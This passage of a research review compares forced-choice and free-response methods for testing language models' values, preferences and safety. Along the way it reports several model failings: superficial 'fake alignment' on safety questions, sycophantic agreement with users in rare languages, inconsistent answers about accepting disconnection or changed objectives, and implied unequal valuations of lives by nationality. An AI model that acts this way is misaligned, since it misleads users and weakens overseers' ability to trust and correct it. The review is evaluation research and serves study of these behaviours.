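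The test is too lenient in one respect, because a series that never changes also passes. A model that always chose the ladder's outcome would get a perfect score while ignoring the property that varied. This may have helped Opus 4.6, the top scorer. Its percentages were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its series showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with an average of 77%.

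Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart. They found the most failures on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This guess is reasonable, but it is based on one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

The two sets of results are compatible. Outcomes picked from a varied list, such as receiving a parrot and an asteroid hitting the Earth, usually differ a great deal in utility, so a model can rank them without cycles and still make mistakes about small improvements. Fitted utilities may then summarise a model's strong preferences well but poorly predict how it would respond to a slightly better offer. Mazeika and colleagues have the broader evidence on whether coherence grows with scale, because the challenge comes mainly from three sizes of one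 model family. The smaller two may also have learned from the outputs of a larger model, which would make size a poor proxy for training.

### When the model can't stay neutral

A forced choice requires a model to answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference between the two outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders converts this pattern into a 50% preference, and doing so made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

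GPT-4o would give the same replies if a slight bias toward the first option settled any close comparison. The replies also don't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the car with $3,000. Someone exactly indifferent between the two would take $3,500 over the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, indifference couldn't explain this, since the model would have to value the two sums equally. Trying more amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 would help to tell these two explanations apart.

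How weak preferences enter the calculation also matters for the survey's most alarming result. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. To calculate these exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each nationality,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If two nationalities have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by 2.3 × a, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

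Suppose the variances again add up to 1. If a is 1, the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life 99% of the time. If a is 0.1, it does so only 59% of the time, even though the exchange rate is still ten to one. In the second case the model hardly responds to the number of lives at stake. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from strongly favouring a nationality, and a reader can't tell from the exchange rate alone which fault the model has.

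Surveys of political opinion raise the same problem. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular online test with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". The only permitted answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". The paper found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, and ten of them had made the models pick one of the four answers.

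Röttger and colleagues gave the test without that demand to ten models of the time. All of them often gave replies the test can't score. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model said that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it argued both sides, and in 22 it argued for one. Only six were refusals. A test with no neutral option therefore discards mostly balanced replies, which may be what the developer wanted.

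Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The researchers worded the opening question in ten ways, asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts", for example, and GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. When they removed the options and let the models answer at length, the positions changed again.

Those models are now very old, but researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical way to compare models on a large scale, but accepts that it misses much of what a model would say in an open-ended answer. The paper cites a 2024 finding by David Rozado that models' political leanings point the same way across several tests. This is some evidence about the direction of a model's leanings, but weaker evidence about what the model would write in an essay on tax, because questionnaires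 can agree with each other without agreeing with the model's essays.

### The same safety questions in two formats

Listing the options usually raises a model's score on a factual exam. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, found the opposite for safety. They wrote questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics, and gave each one to 14 models both as an open question and as a choice between safe and unsafe answers. The table shows the share of questions that each of four of these models passed.

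| Model | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 96.0% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 98.7% | 85.3% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 100% | 45.3% |
| MOSS-SFT | 94.7% | 10.7% |

Unfamiliarity with multiple choice didn't seem to be the cause, since the models averaged 76.2% on 100 science questions with options and 81.5% without them. Wang and colleagues concluded that many models had memorised the style of a safe reply without learning what makes a reply safe, and called this fake alignment. They then trained two of the weakest models on safe answers to the open questions. Both reached 100% on those questions, but on multiple choice one gained only 12 points and the other lost 4. Similarly, in the experiment on factual questions described earlier, training on multiple choice did little to improve free responses.

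The scoring rules probably widened the gap. An open reply passed if GPT-4 found nothing harmful in it, so a vague or evasive reply could pass. A multiple-choice answer passed only if the model picked the safe option in every order the researchers tried. With two options shown in both orders, a model choosing at random would pass 25% of the questions, and one that always picked the first option would pass none. MOSS-SFT's 10.7% may therefore come more from a habit of picking one position than from a preference for unsafe answers. The results show that several models were bad at recognising a safe answer, but not that their safe replies to open questions were "fake", since a model could reply safely without being good at multiple-choice questions about safety.

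A newer comparison asks how models go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, want to know whether a model that departs from its developers' intentions does so in the same way each time, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

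Suppose a question has two options, and the test's designers have labelled one as the aligned answer. If a model picks the other option in a share q of its runs, and error is the squared distance from the labelled answer, then the error is 2q, bias² is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). A model that picks the unaligned option in 12 of 30 runs has an error of 0.80, with 0.32 from bias and 0.48 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60.

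For a single question like this, error-incoherence is 1 − q, the share of runs in which the model gave the aligned answer. A model that slips once in 30 runs scores 0.97, and a model that picks the unaligned option every time scores 0. A high score means that the model's errors are sporadic, not that it makes many of them. The measure is more useful over a set of questions. Suppose two models each give the unaligned answer 10% of the time over ten questions. If the first always fails the same question, it scores 0. If the second fails each question in a tenth of its runs, it scores 0.90. The first looks more like a model with one wrong value, and the second like an unreliable one.

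Hägele and colleagues applied this to questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected or having its objectives changed. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini each question 30 times with the options and 30 times without. When the options were present, error-incoherence generally rose with the length of the model's reasoning. On one question about disconnection, chosen as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run. However, the published results for this format leave out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

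Without options, the researchers couldn't calculate bias, because they couldn't measure how far a free-form answer was from the aligned one. They had avoided using a language model as a judge, to keep the measurements well defined. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how widely the 30 answers spread around their average. This spread also grew with the length of the reasoning, with few exceptions, and here they published every set.

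The results from both formats therefore suggest that models answer less consistently on questions that make them reason for longer. Only the multiple-choice version supports a claim about the share of error that comes from variance. The spread of free-form answers doesn't show whether they were safe. For example, thirty replies that all accept disconnection for different reasons could be more spread out than a mix of "I would accept it" and "I would not accept it".

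These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Ajayi and colleagues, whose GPT-5.4 models became more coherent when they could reason. Questions that prompt long reasoning tend to be harder, and that alone could make the answers vary. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget for the same science exam, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Also, Hägele and colleagues test whether a model repeats its answer to one question, while Ajayi and colleagues test whether its answers to different questions fit together.

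### The case for each format

Free responses are closer to how people use language models. Röttger and colleagues point out that users bring up controversial subjects, but rarely as survey questions. A free response can also include the model's reasons, its doubts and any refusal, which a single-letter answer leaves out. Röttger and colleagues recommend designing tests that imitate a particular use and limiting conclusions to that use.

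Free responses have to be graded, and graders differ. Forced choices need no grader and give the same kind of data for every model. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that forced choices are most attractive where models write badly. They wanted to measure how readily models agree with users in 38 languages, including some, like Khmer and Lao, that are almost absent from the data used to train chatbots to follow instructions. In such languages a model may produce garbled text, and a grader can't easily tell agreement from incompetence.

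The researchers therefore had the models score prepared replies instead of writing their own. Each prompt had one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and the researchers compared the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply scored higher. In all six models, the rate was higher in the five rarest languages than in well-resourced ones. It rose from 24.1% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 28.0% to 57.2% for Mistral 7B.

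This removes the need for a grader, but the results can still reflect incompetence rather than sycophancy. A model that understood neither reply, and favoured each equally often, would have a sycophancy rate of 50%. The six models' averages in the rarest languages were between 35% and 57%, so much of the increase could come from models losing the ability to tell the replies apart. Chance doesn't explain the rates above 70% that Shah and colleagues report for several models on dangerous topics in some of these languages, but familiar phrasing might. The experiment with English and Spanish models showed that comparisons of likelihood are sensitive to it.

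Shah and colleagues accept that the method measures a fixed preference and misses how a model behaves over a conversation, where it might first disagree and then give in. The method also works only on models whose probabilities the tester can read. The six models they tested had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Sorting free answers into listed options

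Some testers combine the formats by letting the model answer freely and having a second model match the answer to options the first never saw. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer's products have polluted a river and the government will ban them in three months, but farmers distrust the alternatives and the dealer's father opposes any change.

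Each dilemma has four hidden options, and each option comes with about 13 points that a well-reasoned answer might cover, such as consequences, legal duties and practical obstacles. The scoring works as follows:

1. The tested model says what it would do and why.
2. A judge model matches the reply to every option consistent with it.
3. For each matched option, the judge counts how many of the listed points the reply covers and converts the count to a percentage.
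4. The final score is the average of these percentages, with a weight of 1.5 for the option that human annotators considered best and 1 for the others.

A reply often combines two courses of action, so it was important to let the two judge models match it to several options. Their rankings of the eight tested models largely agreed when they could do this, but differed when they had to choose a single option. GPT-5.1 came first, with an average of about 65.6 out of 100.

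But the score barely reflects which action a model recommends. A reply that matches the best option and covers 75% of its points, and also matches a second option and covers 50%, scores (1.5 × 75 + 50) / 2.5 = 65. A reply that matches only a bad option and covers 75% of its points scores 75, because the weight has no effect when there is only one match. Hao and colleagues found that changing the weight from 1.1 to 1.9 moved no model's score by more than one point, and took this as a sign of robustness. The small change also means that choosing the best option hardly affects the score. The benchmark mainly measures how thoroughly a model argues, and the prompt helps by naming the five kinds of consideration to cover.

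The design still depends on graders, which can make mistakes. Hao and colleagues tried five judge models and rejected three. Two missed points that the replies had made, and the third, GPT-5.1, credited points they had not made. The remaining two agreed fairly well with human annotators, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.86 on a sample of 500 replies, but one of them, GLM-4.6, was also among the models being tested.

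Between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's replies matched none of the four options. The researchers read 100 of these. In 38, the model offered moral generalities without saying what to do. In the other 62, it recommended outside channels such as the police or the courts, which none of the options included. Such advice may be good in some of the dilemmas, but a reply that matches no option gets no points for its reasons.
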